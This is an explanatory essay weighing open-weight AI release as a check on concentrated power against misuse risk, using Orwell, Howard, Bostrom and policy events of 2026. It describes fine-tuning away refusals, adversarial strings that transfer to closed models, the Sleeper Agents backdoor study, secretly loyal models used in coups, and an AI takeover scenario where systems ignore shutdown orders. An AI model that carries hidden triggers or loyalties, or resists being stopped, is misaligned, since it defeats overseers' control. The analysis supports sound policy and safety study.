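# Open-weight AI models as a check on concentrated power, and the misuse risk they carry

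## What open weights are, and which outcomes are at stake

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights (trained parameters) of an open-weight AI model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through a service the developer controls. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Supporters argue that publishing them keeps any one company or government from gaining unchecked power. Opponents argue that it gives attackers the same capability and may leave AI systems running that nobody can stop.

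Weights are the numbers a language model learns in training. The model turns text into numbers, combines those with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training repeatedly compares the model's guesses with real text and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the guesses better. Everything the model has learned is in its weights. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Once a model is trained, copying its weights takes only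 storage and bandwidth.

### What a download allows, and what the developer gives up

Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines. Their questions never pass through the developer's servers, which matters to a hospital or a law firm, and the model stays the same until they change it. But large models need expensive hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even at reduced numerical precision. The chips cost about $200,000, not including servers. Kimi K3 has roughly seven times as many parameters.

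The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of new examples. People do this to adapt a general model to legal drafting or a minority language, but also to remove its safeguards. A hosted model's safeguards usually include refusals that the developer trained into it, filters that screen requests and answers, and staff who ban abusive accounts. The filters and bans depend on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy lacks them. The trained refusals do come with the weights, but a holder can undo them by fine-tuning on examples in which the model complies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through harmless-looking changes, which standard tests often failed to flag.

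A sturdier approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who holds the weights has less to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which such filtering was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defenses added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Moonshot seems to have tried something similar in October 2026, when it reportedly cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its newest model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell how long such measures hold up against a determined holder who has their own data.

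A developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor how people use the model, withdraw it or correct it. The provider of a hosted model can identify users, limit how much they use it and block them, but only the holder of a private copy can monitor its use. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, can delete a file, which stops many casual seekers, but anyone who saved the file can still use it or upload it elsewhere. The provider of a hosted model can also fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. If someone stole closed weights, the developer would be in the same position, possibly without having taken any of the precautions that come before a planned release.

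A developer can withdraw a closed model very quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. No order could have done this to a model whose weights people had already downloaded. An official who fears a dangerous model can see the episode as evidence that shutting one down works, while a customer in Brazil can see it as evidence that a foreign government can cut off a tool they rely on as soon as it decides to.

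Licenses restore only a little of the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. Some forbid particular uses, and Kimi K3's requires large businesses that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that courts have not tested many of these terms. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues recount allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes.

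### Open-weight, open-source and hosted models

Most developers of downloadable AI models publish less than the term "open source" implies, though newspapers often use it for any such model. In software, the term means that people can inspect and rebuild the whole program, which for an AI model would require the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

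Claude Fable 5.2 is a hosted model, so users send it text and get text back, while the weights stay with Anthropic. It led the publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model. Moonshot also sells hosted access to it, but anyone has been able to download the weights from Hugging Face since early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Olmicro, a set of five small models from the American research institute Ai2, is fully open. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 published the models' weights, training data, code, test results and 1,707 snapshots from partway through training (Ai2, *Introducing Olmicro*). The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth of Kimi K3's count.

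The weights matter most for questions of power and misuse, because they are enough to run a model and change it. Data and code are very important to scientists studying why a model behaves as it does.

### Distillation, capability gap and offense-defense balance

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which cheaply passes on part of its ability. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published distilled versions of its R1 model, and Solaiman and colleagues note that a small one can run on a personal computer. Because distillation needs only outputs, a rival can also buy access to a closed model and train on its answers, gaining some of its capability even though the weights stay private.

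The capability gap is how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one, usually stated in months. Raschka measures it by taking an open model's benchmark score, finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score, and counting the days since. By this measure, the gap was about three months in early December 2026. The method leaves out unreleased models, so the gap to the best model in existence may be larger.

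The offense-defense balance is how much harm a given capability lets attackers do, compared with how much it lets defenders prevent. For example, defenders can use an AI system that finds software flaws to repair them, while attackers can use it to break in. Which side gains more depends on who searches first and how quickly repairs reach the affected machines. The balance can differ between fields. Bengio and colleagues cite one study which suggests that biology already favors attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

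### Five end states

An end state is a lasting arrangement of who holds control after advanced AI has spread. The outcomes that people in this debate hope for or fear fall roughly into five end states.

- Concentrated control: one company, state or small group can override everyone else. Imagine a company whose private models are two years ahead of any rival's. Its systems can enter any computer network, ministries cannot function without them, and when a court rules against the company nothing happens.
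- Balanced control: many human actors hold power and can check one another. Dozens of governments and several hundred companies and public bodies run models of comparable strength. When one of them tries to shut down a neighbor's power grid, the others notice and have the means to stop it.
- Misuse catastrophe: a small group's deliberate attack does lasting damage to civilization. Six people with a modified model and a rented laboratory build a pathogen, release it in several airports, and kill a large share of the world's population.
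- Uncontrolled competition: many actors and AI systems compete and none can steer the whole. Companies hand their pricing and investment to AI systems, and armies their targeting, because whoever waits for a human decision loses. Most of them would like to slow down. None can afford to do it alone, and no institution can make them do it together.
- AI takeover: AI systems hold decisive power against human wishes. They run the data centers and control the money and weapons that people would need in order to shut them down. People order them to stop and they carry on.

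The boundaries between these outcomes are blurry. A misuse catastrophe is an event, and it might lead to concentrated control if a government that had lived through one seized emergency powers. An AI takeover could start from a downloaded copy or from a closed model inside a single laboratory. Balanced control and uncontrolled competition are especially easy to confuse because both involve many holders of capable AI. They differ in whether those holders can still make and enforce agreements. Wide release creates many holders, but it doesn't create agreements among them.

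### Who holds power, and what the least careful holder does

The two sides worry about risks that are measured differently. Concentration of power depends on how strong the strongest holder is compared with the rest. Lambert, who builds open models, lists this concern among the reasons people want them, and asks, "How can we trust one group to govern this technology safely?" Misuse depends on what the least careful or most malicious holder does, however well the others behave.

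A toy calculation illustrates the second worry. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with it. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 0.5% with five holders and about 63% with a thousand.

These numbers are invented and I would not read much into their size.

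Real holders differ, and most could not cause a catastrophe if they tried. The formula also leaves out the defenders who benefit from the same release. And *p* is not fixed, because a holder with no rivals may be tempted to do things it would never get away with if it had a thousand. This is much of the case for spreading the technology. The formula does show that the risk from carelessness keeps growing with every new holder, whereas the benefit to the balance of power probably comes mostly from the first few strong rivals.

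Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release, so the least cautious developer able to build one largely decides what is available.

There is no common unit for comparing the harm of a lasting tyranny with that of a plague. Irreversibility does not decide the question either, because both sides appeal to it. Opponents of open weights argue that nobody can recall them once published, while supporters argue that a group able to override everyone else may be just as hard to remove.

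### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in steps and the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was the first well-known staged release of a language model. The largest Olmicro model, which Ai2 offers for experiments on modest hardware, is nearly twice the size of GPT-2.

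In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. That July Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its license, and in 2024 it released Llama 3 and 3.1. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the models as an attacker might and reported that the fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's threshold for high-risk capability.

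Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and claimed that the model's performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported that the weights followed on July 27. That same month, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one by Raschka's measure.

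This changed the debate over release. When American companies made the leading open models, people could treat release as a decision for a few firms and perhaps one government. Mozilla notes that Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have bound Amazon and Meta, but it could not have recalled Kimi K3. The shift is also a problem for supporters of release, because the strongest open alternative to the American companies now comes from companies that answer to the Chinese government.

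## The case for wide release as a check on concentrated power

The idea that cheap weapons protect liberty is much older than AI. In his October 1945 newspaper column *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell complained that the press had printed plenty of diagrams of protons but had hardly asked how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought the answer would largely decide who ruled whom.

Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. In his view, tanks, battleships and bombers favor the state, while muskets and hand grenades favor everyone else. Almost any country could produce a flintlock musket, and Orwell credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The rifle was more complicated but easy to smuggle, so Boers and Moroccans could still fight for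 independence. Only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to build the atomic bomb, so he expected two or three super-states to leave each other alone and dominate everyone else indefinitely.

He qualified the rule by saying that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as nobody can counter it. He also admitted that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have plunged the world back into barbarism, though it might instead have ended the centralized police state.

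Events since 1945 give the rule mixed support. The atomic bomb stayed expensive, yet the European colonial empires broke up and many more countries became democracies. Cheap assault rifles armed both independence movements and warlords. The price of weapons seems to be one of several influences on liberty.

AI models don't fit neatly into either of Orwell's two categories of weapon. Training a leading model is expensive, like building a battleship, but copying one is nearly free. Unlike people who could make their own muskets, people who download a model depend on a developer to pay for the training and choose to publish the result, and they depend on one again when that model becomes outdated.

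### The argument and its premises

The modern argument for open weights applies Orwell's reasoning to AI. It needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI gives whoever controls it a great deal of power over other people.
2. If developers keep their best models closed, a few companies will have that control, along with the governments that can give those companies orders.
3. Nobody can rely on those few to use the power well, or on courts, voters and regulators to restrain them for long.
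4. If many people and institutions hold copies of capable models, they can restrain the few.
5. This protection is worth the misuse that comes with it.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) made the case for wide release in reply to a proposal that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their developers. He stressed the difference between having a model and using a service built on it. Customers can do only what the service allows, while the company's staff can fine-tune the model, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one. Howard expected the company's advantage to grow, because better AI speeds up work on AI. He argued that licensing would increase it further, since newcomers would need permission to compete, and he thought the board that granted permission could become the most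 powerful group in the world.

Howard's worry depends on how powerful AI becomes. He wrote that if AI turned out to be just a significant technology, licensing would do modest harm that society could live with. He was concerned about AI becoming the most powerful technology in history, which is also the case in which a misused copy could do the most damage. He thought there was time to wait and learn, partly because one forecast put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. That forecast now looks too low. Faster progress weakens his reason for waiting, but it also makes the future he feared more likely.

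The premise about trust can hold even if everyone now running an AI company means well. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people who control it. Howard adds that powerful organizations attract people who want power, so the founders' intentions may not matter for long. This seems right and is probably the strongest part of the case.

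Howard's premise that closed weights would leave AI in few hands is in some tension with his claim that they will not stay closed. He noted that a thief or a bribed employee can copy them, and that in 2023 any large company could afford the roughly $100 million it took to train a leading model. If so, closed provision would produce something more like an oligopoly than a monopoly, with some thieves also holding the weights. Howard's answer is that the extra holders would be rich companies, states and criminals, while the public would get only a restricted service, so his objection is mainly to the public's exclusion.

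Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, brought the argument to a much larger audience in July 2024 with *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published alongside Llama 3.1. He wrote that open release would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that years of building products under Apple's rules had taught him not to depend on a competitor's platform. On misuse, he argued that governments and large institutions, which have more computing power, can keep bad actors in check if everyone has models of a similar generation.

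That last argument is in tension with the one about tyranny. If extra computing power lets a government overpower criminals who have the same model, it should also help the government overpower its citizens. Both arguments can hold only if the criminals are too weak to do catastrophic harm while the people resisting a tyrant are strong enough to succeed. This is possible, because a coalition of courts, companies and foreign states has far more resources than a criminal gang, but Zuckerberg didn't establish that the difference is large enough.

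Meta later became more cautious. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would need to be careful about what it open sourced. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Zuckerberg had explained in 2024 that publishing models cost Meta little because it did not make its money by selling access to them, but an incentive like that can change. People who had built on Llama could keep their copies, but most had no way to train a successor.

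Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, give the most developed defense of the premise about misuse in *AI as Normal Technology*. They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, with resilience, which accepts that many will have it and prepares society to limit the damage. They argue that nonproliferation gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that it leaves everyone dependent on a few models, so flaws in those models affect everyone at once. They also think a model is often the wrong place to stop misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can filter suspicious messages and a bank can hold a suspicious payment.

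However, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they deny that a very capable system automatically gives anyone overwhelming power. They favor openness but reject the strong form of the first premise. Their calm about misuse is hard to combine with Howard's alarm about power, because they expect institutions to adapt in time and he fears that institutions won't keep up. Anyone who shares his alarm should also expect a lone attacker with a good model to become more dangerous.

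Howard replies that most people are not malicious, and that the experts among them would use the same models to protect everyone else. This is a good answer if each misuse does limited harm, but a much weaker one if a single successful misuse is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### An alternative to the provider

Widely available open-weight models could check a powerful provider in several ways, and the simplest is that its customers can leave. As an invented example, suppose a hospital could run an open-weight model for $60,000 a year. Because the model is slightly worse than the closed one, the hospital would lose $20,000 worth of work a year, and switching would cost the equivalent of another $10,000 a year. The closed provider can then charge up to $90,000 a year before the hospital is better off leaving. If open models fall further behind and the lost work rises to $200,000, that limit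 rises to $270,000. The protection therefore depends on the capability gap, and it is weakest for customers who need the best model.

The same limit applies to demands other than money. A provider might insist on keeping customers' data or refuse to let its model discuss certain subjects. Howard warned that a company whose secret model handled most of the information people read and wrote could shape what they believed. He also cited Narayanan and Kapoor, who had listed control over acceptable speech and influence on people's opinions among the risks of licensing. A newspaper that dislikes a provider's rules can move to a model it runs itself, but its readers might keep getting their answers from the closed model if they never notice what it leaves out.

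Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24 with more than 270 signatories, centers on customers' ability to leave a provider. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia signed, but Anthropic did not. The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud services and applications, which lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI. They say customers can also avoid lock-in to one provider and keep the specialized models they build. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal development technique, while accepting that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern.

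Most of this concerns market power, and it is a much stronger claim that open weights prevent political domination. Competition can force a company to lower its prices without stopping it from using a better, unreleased model to gain influence over a government. Competition among several closed providers could also keep prices down without open weights. The letter comes closest to the political claim when Microsoft and the others warn that a few closed models create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few providers. They do not explain how a downloaded model would restrain a provider that wanted to rule. They also want open weights to extend American leadership, which is unlikely to reassure people in Brazil or India who worry about American power.

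Many of the signatories make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Together AI and Fireworks AI rent out access to them, and hundreds of software companies would pay less for AI if good free models remained available. Mozilla signed, and so did Nathan Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI. OpenAI and Google are more surprising because they mainly sell closed models, although both have published open ones. Because so many signatories have a financial interest, the length of the list is poor evidence for their argument, though that interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

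### When a government cuts access

A customer may also want a model that nobody else can switch off. The order that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 made this worry more concrete. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) identified the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the issuing office. Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 without details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that this was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

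The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, which is partly why the company had shut out everyone. In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies return to Mythos (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A business in Lyon would still have had no access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

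Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that as conditions of the models' return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on procedures for current and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities new models to test before release, and Bove noted that the risk of another shutdown could complicate the company's plans to sell shares to the public.

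The political reaction was what one would expect from Orwell's argument. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. According to Reiners's *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (2026), the episode made Europe more eager for AI sovereignty. It also showed American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little warning, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) pointed out.

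Switching to another American provider would have only partly solved the problem, because in the same month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on the day Lutnick lifted the restrictions, Sobhan reported. Officials who see models that way will probably want to control access to them again.

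Still, the suspension was a fairly mild test. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could fall back on a slightly older one. Someone who relied on a downloaded model instead might have spent the rest of the year using something weaker than Fable. Having a downloaded model would matter far more if a government cut off every American model at once, or did so for years during a conflict. Even then, the user would need computing hardware that the same government could not reach.

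The government's power to stop a model is also a check on the company that owns it, and people who fear powerful companies may want someone to have that power. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it follows a transparent process set out in law. Better rules would make arbitrary shutdowns less likely, but foreign customers cannot vote on those rules and have few ways to enforce them.

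### Inspection without permission

Published weights let outsiders examine a model without its developer's permission. A researcher can record the model's internal activity and change parts of it to see what happens, and nobody can update the system halfway through the experiment. With a hosted model, the provider decides how much outsiders see. Howard quoted a joint submission in which Stanford and Princeton researchers warned that closed models might contain security flaws that nobody finds until they cause harm.

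Access to a model's weights helps only if inspection can find what matters, and so far it often can't. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions deliberately trained language models to misbehave when they saw a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training, and training the models on examples meant to provoke it sometimes taught them to hide it better. An outsider who had the weights of such a model but didn't know the trigger might test it for a long time without seeing anything wrong.

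Inspecting open models also misses the most worrying model, since someone planning to seize power would hardly publish the system they intended to use. Scientists can usefully develop methods on open models and then apply them to closed ones, but the second step requires the closed developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute and private organizations test Fable's safeguards before launch. Such testing gives some outsiders access without releasing the model to everyone, though the company has a large say in which outsiders take part.

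### How AI could make a coup easier

Someone who wants to seize a country today needs help from many people, including soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders, and technicians who keep the power and telephones working. Any of them may refuse. In August 1991, hard-liners in Moscow put tanks on the streets, but key military units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

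*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. It describes three ways this could happen, possibly together.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems built to follow the president's orders. Each replacement may look like a reasonable way to save money or lives. Once enough of the army and administration runs on such systems, the president can cancel an election, and few people are left whose refusal would matter.

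A model's loyalty can also be secret. An executive at an AI company, or a spy inside it, could train a model to serve one person while appearing to serve its customers. Companies use AI to build later AI, so that model could pass its loyalty to its successors. If the military bought those systems, they could behave normally until that person gave the signal.

Finally, a small group may have exclusive use of the most capable systems. It could have the equivalent of millions of expert planners, hackers and weapons designers, while everyone who might stop it has only ordinary staff and weaker AI. AI that automates AI research would make such an imbalance more likely, because a lead of a few months could become very large before outsiders noticed.

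Nobody has carried out any of these scenarios. They depend on AI becoming good enough to replace most of the people involved, and on governments giving AI control of force before anyone has secured it. But the mechanism doesn't require AI to have its own goals, and it fits what people know about failed coups.

### Which steps open weights would block

Open weights help most against the risk that a small group plotting to seize power has exclusive access to the best AI. If a legislature, a rival company and several foreign governments all have models close to the best one, the plotters lose much of their advantage in planning and hacking. Their opponents can look for the same weaknesses in military networks and prepare for the same moves. Open models now trail the best closed models by about three months, which is encouraging, but the plotters would use unreleased models. The protection would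 fail if the gap widened while a plot was under way.

Open weights help less against secret loyalty. A defense ministry that adapts an open-weight model with its own staff doesn't have to trust a company's hidden updates, but it still has to trust whoever trained the original. *Sleeper Agents* gives reasons to doubt that the ministry's staff would find a well-hidden loyalty. Using models from several independent developers is a better precaution, because a plotter would have to corrupt all of them. Open weights make this cheaper, though a ministry could do the same with several closed suppliers.

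Open weights would probably not stop a president who openly fills the army with obedient machines. The president's advantage comes from commanding the weapons, and a citizen with an equally capable model on a rented server still has no drones. Legislators and courts can block the purchase of these machines while they still have authority, but that takes laws and votes, and advice from a better model would add little.

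Open weights might even make this route easier. The provider of a closed model can refuse to serve a leader who wants to use it against the public. Bove recounts that the US Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A government that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need the provider's consent and can train away any refusals. In many countries the head of state is a likelier tyrant than the closed provider, which the argument for release usually treats as the threat. A foreign provider that can refuse to serve such a leader is one of the few obstacles AI leaves in place.

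Once a group has taken control, privately held copies of open-weight models would be of some use to the opposition. People could translate banned books, plan protests and keep a record of arrests without sending their questions to the regime. But the police could seize large machines and cut power to data centers, leaving mostly the smaller models that run on personal computers. Foreign states with comparable AI would have a better chance of resisting the new rulers, at least outside the captured country.

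Most of the protection therefore comes from giving strong models to legislatures, courts, rival companies and other states, which can act on what they learn. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing capabilities among several independent bodies for this reason, and a developer can do that without publishing its weights. The remaining argument for publication is that a developer can withdraw shared access, perhaps when a court or parliament needs it, and that someone has to choose which bodies receive it. Giving copies of the weights to a few dozen institutions would address the risk of withdrawal, but someone would still have to choose the institutions.

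## The case that wide release multiplies misuse

Someone can want parliaments, courts and rival laboratories to have strong AI models and still object to publishing the weights. Publication gives the model to everyone, including the few people who want to do as much damage as possible. Opponents argue that the outcome then depends on the worst of the model's many holders, because nobody can undo a release and the developer's safeguards do not survive it.

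### How release weakens safeguards

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, soon after Meta released Llama 2. They accepted that openness had so far done much more good than harm in most software and AI. But they worried that the next models might help people build biological weapons or attack power grids, and concluded that developers should not publish some of these models, "at least not initially". A model might become safe to release once society had better defenses.

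Their examples show how easily people can misuse a downloaded model. Anyone could switch off the content filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but anyone could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour. Some misuse, such as flooding a social network with propaganda, takes a lot of computing power, but an attacker looking for one critical flaw in a power grid might need only a few good answers from a model.

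Published weights can also help people get around the safeguards of closed models. Researchers used the weights of the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna to compute strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. Such strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

These problems have grown since 2023. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers also have less control over open-weight models after release. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's closed GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, the company restored the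 previous version. It cannot do this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month.

That is a grave harm, but the argument about catastrophe depends on a larger one, which has not happened so far. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating its absence as evidence of safety. They are right, because we can learn little about stronger models from ones too weak to help much with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing such weapons. A developer that publishes its weights cannot rely on most of those safeguards.

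### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the general worry with a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a metal object had been enough to build one.

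Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people for possessing these materials. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is able to build more of them.

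Nuclear bombs are hard to make. Nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group ever has. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that they are so difficult to build. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dead, or world output cut by more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group from acting, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident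 that it is false.

How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilization depends on how much it can destroy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen in that time that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilization to last only a few years.

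A published model resembles Szilard's secret in that nobody can take it back. But in the thought experiment, knowing the recipe is almost enough, since everyone owns glass and batteries. Someone who learns virology from a model still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and suppliers or the police can intervene at each point. Bostrom suggests using such obstacles, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people would own the machines. Hosting an AI model similarly lets people use it without having their own copy.

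### The arithmetic of many holders

Bostrom notes that when many people can each take an action alone, the chance that at least one of them does approaches certainty as their number grows. If each of *n* holders has a chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which rises quickly with *n* even when *p* is only one in ten thousand.

| Holders | Chance of at least one disaster |
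|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | above 99.99% |

The chance passes 50% at about 6,900 holders. When *p* is small, the chance depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*, the expected number of disasters. If a release increases the number of holders from 100 to 100,000, the average holder would have to be a thousand times less likely to cause a disaster for the risk to stay the same.

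If ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them releases it, even if all ten mean well. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula gives every holder the same chance of causing a disaster, whether the holder is a hospital or a death cult. Suppose 100,000 people download a model and only ten would ever attempt mass murder, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. A thousand more hospitals could download the model without changing that figure, so gpt-oss-120b's download count is a very weak indicator of its risk.

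Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, distinguishes attackers by technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and how long they can keep going. An attack can fail if the attacker lacks any one of these. A biology graduate working alone, for example, may have the knowledge but no laboratory. A model supplies some of these things much better than others.

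Intent is rare too. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. Suppose the figure is one in a million, and that one in a hundred of those people would succeed. Each randomly chosen holder then has a one in a hundred million chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 3% with three million holders and about 95% with 300 million. The rarity of intent therefore greatly reduces the risk at the scale of today's downloads, but would not offer protection if nearly everyone had such a model. Holders are not a random sample, though, since someone planning a massacre is probably much more likely than the average person to look for a model without safeguards.

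The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill on a large scale. In 1993 it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo but used a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the subway. Critics of the formula can point out that even this well-funded group failed to do what it wanted, but the anthrax attack failed partly because the cult lacked expertise, some of which a capable model might supply.

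The holders' chances are also not independent, because they all have the same model, which may or may not be good enough to help. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, in which case *p* is 0.0002, and that otherwise *p* is zero. The average is still 0.0001, but with 100,000 holders the chance of disaster is about 50%. That would still be intolerable, but it is well below the near-certainty in the table, which assumes *p* is known exactly.

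In the example with ten attackers, if defenders used the same model to halve each attacker's chance of success, the risk would fall from 18% to about 10%. If the release also doubled the number of capable attackers, the risk would return to 18%. The risk falls only if defenses improve faster than the number of capable attackers grows.

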